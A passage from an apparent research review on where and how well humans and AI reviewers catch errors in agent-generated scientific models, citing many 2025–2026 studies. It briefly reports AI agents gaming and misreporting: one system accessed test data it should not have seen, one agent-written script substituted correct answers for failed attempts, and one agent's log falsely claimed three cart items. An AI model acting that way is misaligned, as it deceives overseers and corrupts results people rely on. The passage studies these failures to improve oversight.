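The proxy began each checkpoint with no memory of earlier reviews. Lei and colleagues preferred it to a human expert partly because an expert might already know the published answers. A language model might know them too, since some of the problems come from a benchmark collection published in 1986. A second agent, also running Opus 4.8, checked each of the proxy's decisions before passing it on, and later graded the runs against the published answers. The researchers say that the proxy never received those answers,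 but don't say the same of the second agent.

The 27 corrections probably helped, but every run included review, so nobody knows how many of the 16 successful runs would have passed without them.

### What the two experiments support

In both HLER and MarkovSim, the reviewer judges what the model is for and whether the approach makes sense, while software checks most of the construction. The results fit this arrangement, since the fixed scripts had the clearer effect in HLER and MarkovSim's own checks caught most faults in the step where they arose.

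The experiments are less useful for choosing among gates. In HLER, the three gates were always on or off together, so any benefit could have come entirely from the question gate or not from it at all. Testing every combination of the three gates would take eight versions of the system. MarkovSim had the same gates in every run. Its record shows when faults became visible, which helps in placing checks, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the reviewer had looked somewhere else.

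Both experiments give some reason to keep a final review. The paper on the rural health scheme reached the publication gate, and one of MarkovSim's unit conflicts was found only at the end. But the reversed sign shows that a final review can miss an error in the number it is meant to check.

*meta-pipe* (2026) describes a system that combines the results of medical studies in ten stages, with five mandatory human gates. Its developers regard the gates as a way to build trust and say that nobody has yet tested whether the gates improve accuracy.

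### Experiments that change the timing

No published experiment appears to have varied only the stage at which humans review a scientific model. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their system takes a machine-learning topic from an idea to a finished paper in 23 stages. They wrote expert advice in advance and inserted it at different stages on ten topics. They then scored the papers from 1 to 10 and accepted any that scored at least 5.

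| Where the advice went in | Valid papers (of 10) | Accepted papers | Average score of valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Three early stages (literature, hypothesis, design) | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| Three late stages (analysis, draft, final check) | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Two early stages and one late (literature, design, final check) | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| All six of the early and late stages | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
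| Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

Early and late advice each led to three accepted papers. Late advice had a higher average score, but that average covers only six papers because four topics produced no valid paper. Advice on the draft can't supply a result that the experiment never produced. Early advice could prevent this problem. On one topic, it cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60, which the system had time to run. But early advice did little to stop a later draft from overstating the findings.

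Splitting three pieces of advice between the beginning and end of the process produced five accepted papers, and giving advice at all six stages produced seven. Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen interventions work better than either full automation or approval at every stage. The sample is too small to be sure, because a gap as wide as seven papers against two would arise about 7% of the time even if advice made no difference. Most interventions in the mode that covered all 23 stages were approvals without advice, so its weaker result doesn't show that frequent review does harm. Liu and colleagues also count the interventions inconsistently, reporting 6 in one place and 19 in another for the best mode.

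A more basic limitation of the study as a test of placement is that the advice changed in content as well as timing, since the early advice dealt with the design and the late advice with the claims. The researchers had also written the advice beforehand, so nobody had to find an error.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested timing more cleanly, though outside science, in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed a necessary piece of information from the instructions for 84 agent tasks, then supplied that same information 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, so only the timing changed. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

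On a set of short tasks that required software tools, giving agents a missing goal helped most when they received it early. Agents solved 78% of the tasks when they learned the goal 10% of the way through, almost as many as when they had it from the start (80%). They solved 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through and 39% when they learned it 70% of the way through, no better than the 40% they solved without ever learning it. When the missing information was which data to use, the success rate fell more slowly, from 46% when agents received it 10% of the way through to 36% when they received it halfway through, compared with 33% when they never received it.

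The pattern did not hold on every set of tasks. On a set of software repairs, agents that learned the goal at the 90% point still solved 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for those that never learned it, perhaps because code is easy to rewrite. On a set of office tasks, the timing of the goal made no clear difference. The steep decline on the tool tasks was measured on only 18 combinations of a task and a language model.

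These results support confirming the goal of a scientific model before the agent starts work, especially if it will be hard for the agent to change course later. They provide less evidence about review, because Gulati and colleagues always supplied correct information, whereas a reviewer reading a specification may not realize that anything is missing.

In a direct test, researchers would give reviewers the same flawed models and the same amount of time, and randomly assign each reviewer to see the plan, the code or the finished result. The test would have to be much larger than the experiments so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the earlier four-stage example, where the share of faulty models was 15% in one case and 25% in the other, researchers would need about 250 models in each group.

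## Whether human reviewers find the errors

The four-stage example assumed that reviewers catch 30% or 60% of errors, and the best arrangement of gates depended on which rate was right. Researchers have measured detection rates from below 1% to about 65%, depending on what people had to find, how long they had and what help they got.

### How to measure detection

The detection rate is the number of errors a reviewer finds divided by the number present. If a model contains ten errors and a reviewer finds three, the rate is 30%. A reviewer could reach 100% by marking every line as wrong, so the rate means little without a count of false alarms, which are reports of errors that don't exist. Someone has to investigate each false alarm, and after enough of them a team may stop listening to the reviewer.

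Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know how many errors there are, so they usually plant a known number of harmful errors in a piece of work and count how many the reviewers report. But the result depends on which errors they plant. Reviewers in an experiment also know that they are supposed to look for problems, which may make them more careful than usual.

In a field audit, experts search real work, such as published articles, for errors that earlier reviewers missed. The errors are real, but an audit can't show what share of all errors reviewers missed, because nobody counted the ones they caught before publication and the auditors may have missed some too. If auditors find errors in 25 of 100 articles, at least 25 articles got through review with an error, but reviewers may have missed more or less than 25% of the errors.

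Two independent audits of the same work can give a rough estimate of the total number of errors in it. Suppose one audit finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second audit found half of the first one's errors. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 10 errors are half of the total, so there are about 20. The two audits found 16 different errors between them, so about 4 remain unfound. This estimate is usually too low, because both audits tend to find the same easy errors.

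Software projects keep records of bugs, but even these may not show how good reviewers are. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 500 cases in which human reviewers caught a bug before new code went into a project and 500 in which people found it only afterwards. They chose equal numbers to test AI reviewers on both, so the even split doesn't mean that human reviewers catch half of all bugs.

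### One hour with an agent's paper

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report the planted-error experiment closest to reviewing a generated model. Their research system keeps a detailed record of every step it takes, and in one run it built models to predict how mutations change a protein's function. The researchers used AI agents to write a paper about part of that run, then altered the paper so that it misreported the code and logs. Language models proposed 75 alterations, and the researchers kept 36 after discarding the easy ones, the duplicates and those that would be almost impossible to find in the time available.

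Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour each to find errors. Four, chosen at random, received the paper and the code. They could search the code for keywords but couldn't use AI tools. The other four also received the full record of the run and an audit agent, an AI that could search the record, answer questions about it and point to evidence.

| | Paper and code only | With the audit agent |
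|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer (of 36) | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Detection rate | 0.7% | 9.7% |

Both groups of reviewers missed nearly all of the planted errors. Three of the four reviewers without the agent found none, and the average reviewer with it missed more than 32. Reviewers with the agent did find 14 times as many errors as reviewers without it, a result that Queen and colleagues emphasize.

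At rates this low, the placement of review hardly matters. If the gates in the four-stage example caught 10% of errors, gates at all four stages would leave 31% of models faulty, compared with 34% without review. The experiment was harder than many real reviews, though, because reviewers had only 60 minutes to find 36 errors, and the researchers had already removed the easy ones.

Findings that didn't match a planted error may still be correct, because a paper written by an agent can also contain errors that nobody planted. For example, an audit agent discovered that the system had downloaded test data it wasn't supposed to see. The 20 unmatched findings in one group and 19 in the other are probably a mixture of real errors, debatable criticisms and false alarms. The audit agent also raised at least one false alarm, a claimed statistical inconsistency that it withdrew after a reviewer pointed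 to evidence in a figure.

Eight reviewers are enough to detect a very large difference, but not to establish its size. Eight people can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. If every reviewer with the agent found more errors than every reviewer without it, a separation that complete would arise by chance in 2 of the 70 divisions, or about 3% of the time. The size is uncertain because an average of 3.5 could mean that one talented reviewer found eight errors and the other three found two each. All eight also read the same paper, so the result might not hold for another paper or field. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

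The comparison also doesn't show why the audit agent helped. Reviewers without it had no AI help, although a working scientist could ask an ordinary coding agent to compare a paper with its code. The gain may have come from DiscoveryAgent's detailed records, or mostly from having an AI do the searching. The planted errors were also all in the paper's text, so the experiment tested whether people notice when a paper misreports an analysis, but not whether they notice when the analysis itself is wrong, as with the infectious period of 3 days in the epidemic model.

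### Judging a single answer

Detection was much higher when people only had to decide whether one answer was right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that looks things up on websites and shows its steps and screenshots as it works. Its tasks are far simpler than building a scientific model, but the reviewer must also judge a plausible answer at the end of a long record.

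In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

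The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished task. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short text with links to screenshots as evidence. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. But each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of this gap. Participants took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

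In the third study, the researchers built the specification into a new display, with highlights and links to the agent's record, and compared it with the original. Twelve new participants judged two right and two wrong answers with each display, with about five minutes per answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
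| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The detection rate was 54% with both displays. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, only because there were two fewer false alarms. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, but with so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

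The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so a manager could have asked for a second review when confidence was low. With the new display, they were equally sure either way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement contributed to this change. The check marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark.

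### Errors in human-written code

People also miss errors in human-written code. The Institute for Replication, which organizes researchers to recheck published work, audited 110 economics and political science articles from leading journals. Brodeur reports in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* that the teams found coding errors in about a quarter of them. Excluding minor problems such as broken file paths, they found errors in 26% of the 79 economics articles and 16% of the 31 political science articles. Some errors were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabeled main treatment variable, but not all of the errors affected an article's conclusions.

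All of these articles had passed peer review. Most of the journals also have a data editor, who checks that an article's code reproduces its published results. That check can't catch a silent error, because a script that counts some people twice will produce the same wrong number every time. Peer reviewers rarely see the data and code, so many of these errors got through because nobody looked for them.

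The audit teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article. Brodeur still thinks the true error rate is probably higher than the one they found, since the teams may have missed some errors and many of them didn't have the raw data or the code that cleaned it. The sample also wasn't random, and overrepresented studies with public data. The audits don't show whether agents make more or fewer errors than people. To find that out, the same auditors would have to check code written by each.

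Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, included one trap in a coding test for applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants analyzed data from an invented trial of a teaching program in two states. Missing test scores were coded as 99, as the guide to the data stated. An applicant who forgot to remove the 99s would find that the program raised scores by about 0.15 standard deviations in one state and lowered them by about 0.16 in the other, although the true effects were close to zero.

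Beforehand, every applicant read about six real studies in which similar programs had raised scores, so a negative effect would look suspicious. A random half of the applicants analyzed the state with the false negative effect first, and the rest began with the false positive one. The order let Ferman and Finamor work out what made people notice the error:

- Anyone who removed the 99s when the first result would have been positive needed no warning from the results.
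- If more people removed them when the first result was negative, the extra ones were reacting to a surprising result.
- Anyone who began with the negative result and removed the 99s only in the second state, where the result was positive, was probably reacting to the contradiction between the two.

The main analysis covers 788 applicants who had already shown that they could run a regression.

| What it took to find the error | Share of applicants |
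|---|---|
| Nothing unusual in the results | 7.8% |
| A surprising result | 1.4% |
| Two results that contradicted each other | 0.5% |
| Did not find it | about 90% |

The 1.4% is uncertain because it is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051) and relies mainly on a comparison that the researchers added after the experiment. The comparison they had planned gave a similar figure, 1.0%, but with a standard error of 2.0 points. The 90% is much more reliable. Nearly all the applicants who fell into the trap got opposite effects in two states from the same program and still didn't find the cause.

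Skill helped, but not much. In the full sample, 9.6% of applicants with above-average scores on the opening questions found the error when the first result looked normal, compared with 3.9% of the rest. These applicants were checking their own code in a job test, and nobody had asked them to look for errors, so a reviewer would probably do better. But they were in a similar position to a scientist who asks an agent for an analysis, sees that it runs and reads the result.

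### Labels on AI-written work

People might check something more carefully if they know an AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this with an eye tracker in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files in which some passages were labelled as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented AI tool. People had written all of the original code, and each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference in how participants read it must have come from the label.

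The participants looked at labeled passages up to 60% longer, with the largest increase on more complex code. But they didn't seem to read more closely. People make shorter eye movements when they read in detail, and the length of these movements was about the same with and without the label. The researchers had planted faults in all four files but didn't measure how many the participants found. They cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. This doesn't prove that looking longer helps, because someone who has just spotted a bug is also likely to keep looking at it.

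Labels can also change which code people prefer. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals pairs of AI-written patches for real security flaws and asked them to choose the better patch in each pair. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them change their choice. Most participants ignored the labels, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted that the label was the reason.

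This is the opposite of automation bias, but it isn't a reliable safeguard, because someone who distrusts all AI-written work will reject good patches along with bad ones. All the patches in this experiment had passed the relevant tests, and Iannone and colleagues recorded which ones people preferred, not whether they noticed any flaws.

### Reviews that start from an AI's comments

Many teams now have an AI review code first and give its comments to a human reviewer. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects the human review. They planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to errors in logic, in 12 small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. The developers started some reviews without comments, some with comments by GPT-4, and some with a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers presented as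 an AI's work.

The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's comments in their final reviews, and mostly looked at the places it had pointed to. They reported more minor problems than developers who worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones. They weren't any faster either. Even the complete list saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

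GPT-4 is an old model, and Yang and colleagues found that the best AI reviewers improved quickly during 2026. Better comments would help with the errors the AI finds, but they may not help with the ones it misses, because a person who mainly checks what the AI flags is unlikely to find errors elsewhere.

This also makes a second human reviewer less useful. Two people who each find 54% of errors independently would together find 79% (1 − 0.46²). The developers who worked without AI comments looked in different places from one another, but those who started from the same AI review tended to look in the same places, so a second reviewer from that group would find far fewer additional errors.

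### Why reviewers miss errors

Psychologists studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Both can happen when people review an agent's work. A developer who doesn't read the parts of a program that the AI left without comment risks an error of omission. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study made an error of commission by believing the agent's log, which recorded that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart on the screen contained two.

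People may accept a machine's work even after they notice something wrong. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. This can be reasonable, because checking takes effort and most checks will find nothing if the machine is usually right.

Reviewers also tend to judge the process instead of the result. In the second Magentic-UI study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps seemed logical or were the ones they would have taken. This may be why the flowchart had the lowest detection rate, since it can show a sensible plan while hiding a mistake in one step. The faulty epidemic model would also seem sound to a reviewer who judged it by its plan, because the plan is a textbook SEIR model and the error is in a single number.

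Evidence can reassure people even when they don't examine it. Some participants accepted wrong answers because there was a screenshot for every requirement, and some thought they had checked thoroughly though they hadn't opened every screenshot. People also checked whatever was easiest, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Software can check the arithmetic in a scientific model better than it can check the other parts.

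Errors may also be harder to spot when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They had got used to answering "no" and gave up sooner. No one appears to have tested this with generated models, but half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong. If an agent is wrong only 5% of the time, its reviewers may catch fewer than 54% of its errors.

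Rare errors also make a reviewer's warnings less reliable. If p is the share of results that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the share of right results that the reviewer rejects, then

share of rejections that are justified = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

With the original Magentic-UI display, half of the outputs contained errors. Reviewers rejected 54% of the faulty outputs and 8% of the correct ones, so 87% of rejections were justified. If only 5% of outputs contained errors and reviewers were just as accurate, only about 25% of rejections would be justified, and a team in a hurry might start to overrule the reviewers.

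Many reviewers also don't have enough time. An audit team spends days on one article, while a scientist may have an hour for an agent's whole project. This makes the other problems worse, because a sensible plan, a check mark or an expected result gives a busy reviewer a reason to stop checking.

### Conditions that raise detection

Software engineers tried to solve these problems decades ago by making review slow and formal. In the best-known method, which Michael Fagan of IBM described in 1976, inspectors had fixed roles, studied the code beforehand and then went through it together in a meeting. Yang and colleagues explain that most teams have since moved to lighter reviews, in which a few people comment quickly when it suits them. They also cite research that found fewer defects after release in code that more people had helped to review, and a smaller share of useful comments on larger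 changes. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that reviewers should get an agent's work in small pieces, and that more than one person should review the important pieces.

Reviewers also need access to the agent's record and a quick way to search it. The DiscoveryAgent experiment was small, but the difference between the groups was large enough to support this. An audit agent is most useful when it leads the reviewer to the original evidence, as it did for the reviewer who used a figure to show that the agent was wrong. An agent's summary or check marks can repeat its mistakes.

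The reviewer's task should be as specific as possible. Asking whether each parameter in the code matches the specification gives a definite answer for every value, while a reviewer asked whether the model is right may judge only whether the approach looks sensible. A list of the agent's assumptions, and of anything it looked for but couldn't find, gives the reviewer more to test. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies praised the lists of assumptions, but the controlled comparison found no gain in error detection from the display that included them.

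When an AI also reviews the work, people should probably write down their own findings before they see its comments, because AI comments narrowed the developers' attention in the study by Tufano and colleagues. The study didn't test this approach. It would take some time, since the person would have to read the AI's comments afterward.

Reviewers should check a result equally thoroughly whether or not it looks right. Most of Ferman and Finamor's applicants failed to investigate even a surprising result, so a team can't rely on surprise to prompt a search for errors. A short list of checks that someone always carries out, such as looking for codes that stand for missing data, would have caught the applicants' error whatever the result.

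For the most important models, a second person can rebuild the analysis from the specification without seeing the original code. Some Institute for Replication teams did something similar by recoding analyses in different statistical software. In 23 attempts, they found major differences three times and minor ones ten times. Some of these differences may come from the software rather than from mistakes, but each gives the team a specific place to look.

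Finally, a team can measure its own detection rate by planting errors in real work and removing them after the review. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Narrowing that range to about 10 points either side of the estimate would take more than 90 planted errors. That is too many for a single model, but a team could collect them over a year of reviews.

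## Whether automated reviewers can replace people

People given an hour to check an agent's paper missed at least nine in ten of the planted errors, even with an audit agent's help. An AI reviewer reads faster and costs far less. To replace a person, it would have to find at least as many of the errors that matter and raise so few false alarms that nobody needs to check its reports. Researchers have measured how many errors AI reviewers find much more often than how many false alarms they raise.

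### Detection rates that rose quickly

The fastest documented progress comes from economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) needed an automated reviewer because their project had generated 1,000 papers on the effects of taxes, subsidies and laws, too many for experts to read. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they wrote a codebook of the errors such papers can contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and used papers with known errors to measure how many each AI reviewer detected.

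| Best models at the time | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 30% |
| February 2026 | about 83% |
| July 2026 | 99% |

The cheapest way to reach a 50% detection rate also became about 90 times cheaper in a year.

The 99% detection rate comes from one configuration, Codex 5.6 Sol, on papers that contained a single error each. Detection fell when a paper contained more than one error, and a generated model could easily contain several. CRED counts only the kinds of errors in its codebook, which its developers expect to revise. They measured precision, the share of reported errors that are real, on an older configuration, so there is no matching false alarm rate for Codex 5.6 Sol.

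A team could still save time if the AI's confidence scores predicted its errors, because people could then check only the doubtful cases. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the scores weren't reliable enough for this.

### Reviewers with the full record

One way to stop a reviewer from scoring well by flagging everything is to combine precision and the detection rate in a single number, F1:

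F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Suppose a paper makes 100 claims and 10 are wrong. An auditor that flags all 100 has a detection rate of 100% but a precision of 10%, so its F1 is 0.18. An auditor that flags 10 claims and is right about 9 of them has an F1 of 0.90.

Queen and colleagues inserted errors into claims from DiscoveryAgent's research and had an AI auditor look for them in the system's records. The auditor's F1 score was 0.965. On a single set of claims, an F1 that high means the precision and detection rate were both at least 93%.

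The auditor could do this because DiscoveryAgent stores every request with its result and a snapshot of the code, so a reviewer can trace each claim to the work behind it. A report can contain a wrong number and still be internally consistent, so a reviewer who has only the report has nothing to check the number against. The record also helps researchers fix errors. After audit agents discovered that the system had seen its test data, the researchers found the round where this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the affected work.

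A much larger experiment also suggests that access matters. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed each other's work. Most of the studies involved small language models, so an agent could check a result by running code. Agents that recalculated headline findings from the saved output reproduced every claim they tested. But an agent that edited a journal the agents had founded read the code of three submissions and found within 15 minutes that the code in each didn't match the claims. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

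The journal's ordinary reviewers saw only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, apparently because those versions disclosed the limitation. Their objections were therefore almost no evidence that a draft still had the flaw, though each review cost less than four cents. Another editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms the reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

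Automated reviewers with access to code still raise false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects in AI-written code and 69 sound changes. Automatic checks followed by an AI code review stopped 64 of the 65 defects. The developers tried several language models as the reviewer, which caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The developers chose the model that caught the most defects, which also rejected the most sound work. That may be a good trade if an agent can try again, but not if a scientist has to answer 40 mistaken objections.

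### Large gaps between reviewers

AI review can mean very different things. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and small misquotations to percentages that added up to more than 100. Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers, with instructions ranging from one sentence asking for a referee report to 978 lines.

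| Language model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, the best and worst of these three models were about 50 percentage points apart in both fields.

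Giving an automated reviewer tools helped only when it used them. Claude Code could run Python and download cited papers. With the short prompt, it ran no scripts on the astrophysics papers and found 28.8% of the errors, fewer than the same language model found without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0%. It still never downloaded a cited paper and caught only 26.7% of the citation errors. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, is required to retrieve the cited papers and caught 46.7%.

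Most of the reviewers had false alarm rates below 10% on clean copies of the papers. But 30% of their mathematical objections were false in astrophysics, and 67% were false in machine learning. A panel of AI models made many of these judgments, and people checked detection in only one paper.

### Errors of omission

Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls and questions of interpretation out of their test because such problems rarely have a clear right answer. Other researchers have tried to include them.

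In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of the missed deletions removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. Without that statement, a careful reader would ask whether the researchers had tried several analyses and kept the best.

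Pooling the systems helped a lot, but less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent. If the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, each at its own rate, all eleven would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 times, so together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it is unknown how many of the other comments were right.

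Detection was far lower on instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to behave in a software project. Like the specification of a scientific model, these files are ordinary prose that an agent acts on, and no test can show whether a rule in them is necessary or complete. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected and checked 1,912 concerns that people had raised about such files, then gave three AI reviewers the same files and the full project.

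| Concern | Number raised by people | Found by the best AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 648 | 27 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 10 |
| The content has no practical value | 146 | 1 |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 98 | 5 |
| The file refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 |
| All concerns, including other kinds | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) |

The three reviewers together found 6.9%. In one case, an AI reviewer praised the folder structure even though a file referred to a directory that didn't exist.

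These figures aren't ordinary detection rates, because human reviewers of the same work often raise different points too. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the concerns a second person would have found. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison for scientific papers. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and another human raised 25.8%. By that measure, AI reviewers of papers did as well as an extra person, but 3.9% on instruction files still looks very low.

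The scientists also rated whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine, so the AI reviewers may have scored higher because they left out weaker points. They still made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated people. They often lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods, lost track of material in long supplements or exaggerated small problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should work alongside people.

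### Shared blind spots

Knowledge of a subfield matters most when the specification leaves something out. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions and asked AI reviewers to check the code without a specification. In every run, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an error in the leap-year rule. It did much worse on code that looks wrong only to someone who knows a convention. One function interpolated interest rates linearly between known dates, where bond markets use a logarithmic method, and Claude called it correct in all five reviews.

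Zietsman then gave four AI reviewers from three model families another five functions. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude asserted in all five runs that the swapped values were the official ones, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. All four reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all 20 runs.

These experiments are small, and Zietsman designed the bugs to test the idea that AI reviewers miss the same kinds of errors because they learned from similar data. Using a model from another company helps where its knowledge differs, as with the fuel reserves, but not with a rule that neither model has learned. In the study by Kim and colleagues, criticisms by different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers, so each extra AI reviewer is likely to add less than an extra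 person would.

Writing the convention down largely solves the problem. In an early version of Zietsman's second experiment, comments in the code stated the right conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them because the reviewers were just comparing the code with the comments. A generated model has the same weakness when the agent and the reviewer come from the same family. MarkovSim's agent and reviewer were both Claude models, and the reviewer let through a stress with the wrong sign.

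### Second looks

An obvious remedy for a careless AI review is to increase the model's effort. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this on 90 software patches that had passed their original tests. Stricter tests and further checks showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, and could write and run their own tests.

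The models accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected correct ones in only 27 of 315. More effort helped. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate for any model at any setting. But in 32 of the 55 cases, the user's request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Whether those patches were wrong depends on what the user wanted, which a reviewer can't determine from the code or the test.

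Every scientific model is wrong in some way, so a reviewer also has to work out which flaws affect the decision. If an epidemic model overstates hospital admissions by 10% under every vaccination strategy, the best strategy stays the same, but if it overstates them under only one, the ranking may change.

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, built 29 pairs of problems around this distinction, using a simulator of the computers that run language models. Both problems in a pair had the same flaw in the simulator and the same recommended design, but the recommendation was right in one and wrong in the other. A reviewer that always trusted the simulator would score 50%. A reviewer that always spotted the flaw and rejected every recommendation, without considering whether the flaw affected the decision, would also score 50% if it chose correctly among the alternatives.

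GPT-6 Sol, one of the 13 language models tested, averaged 66%. It chose correctly in about 95% of the problems where the simulator was right and 37% of those where the simulator was wrong. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did much better, and their scores were close to the near-perfect ones they had with an accurate simulator.

Hwang and colleagues also asked each model to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered, without giving it new information. This helped the strongest models return to correct recommendations they had abandoned, but several others made new errors. When the researchers showed two of the models only the simulator's code and settings, without its results, both judged about as well as before or better. This weakly supports the case for reviewing a scientific model before anyone sees its results.

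### What a false alarm costs

Checking an AI's reports can take more time than the AI saved. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined a widely shared analysis in which Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 "major errors" in 659 astrophysics papers. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, checked a few of the reports about papers he knew. Claude had flagged one paper's claim that a simulation of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was generous but supported by evidence. Claude's proposed correction relied heavily on a calibration that astronomers generally avoid.

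A few reports about familiar papers can't establish how many of the 872 are false. But checking them all would be expensive. Kim and colleagues' scientists spent about 9.5 minutes on each criticism, and at that rate 872 reports would take 138 hours of expert time. The cost of finding each real error also depends on precision:

expert time per real error = time per report / precision

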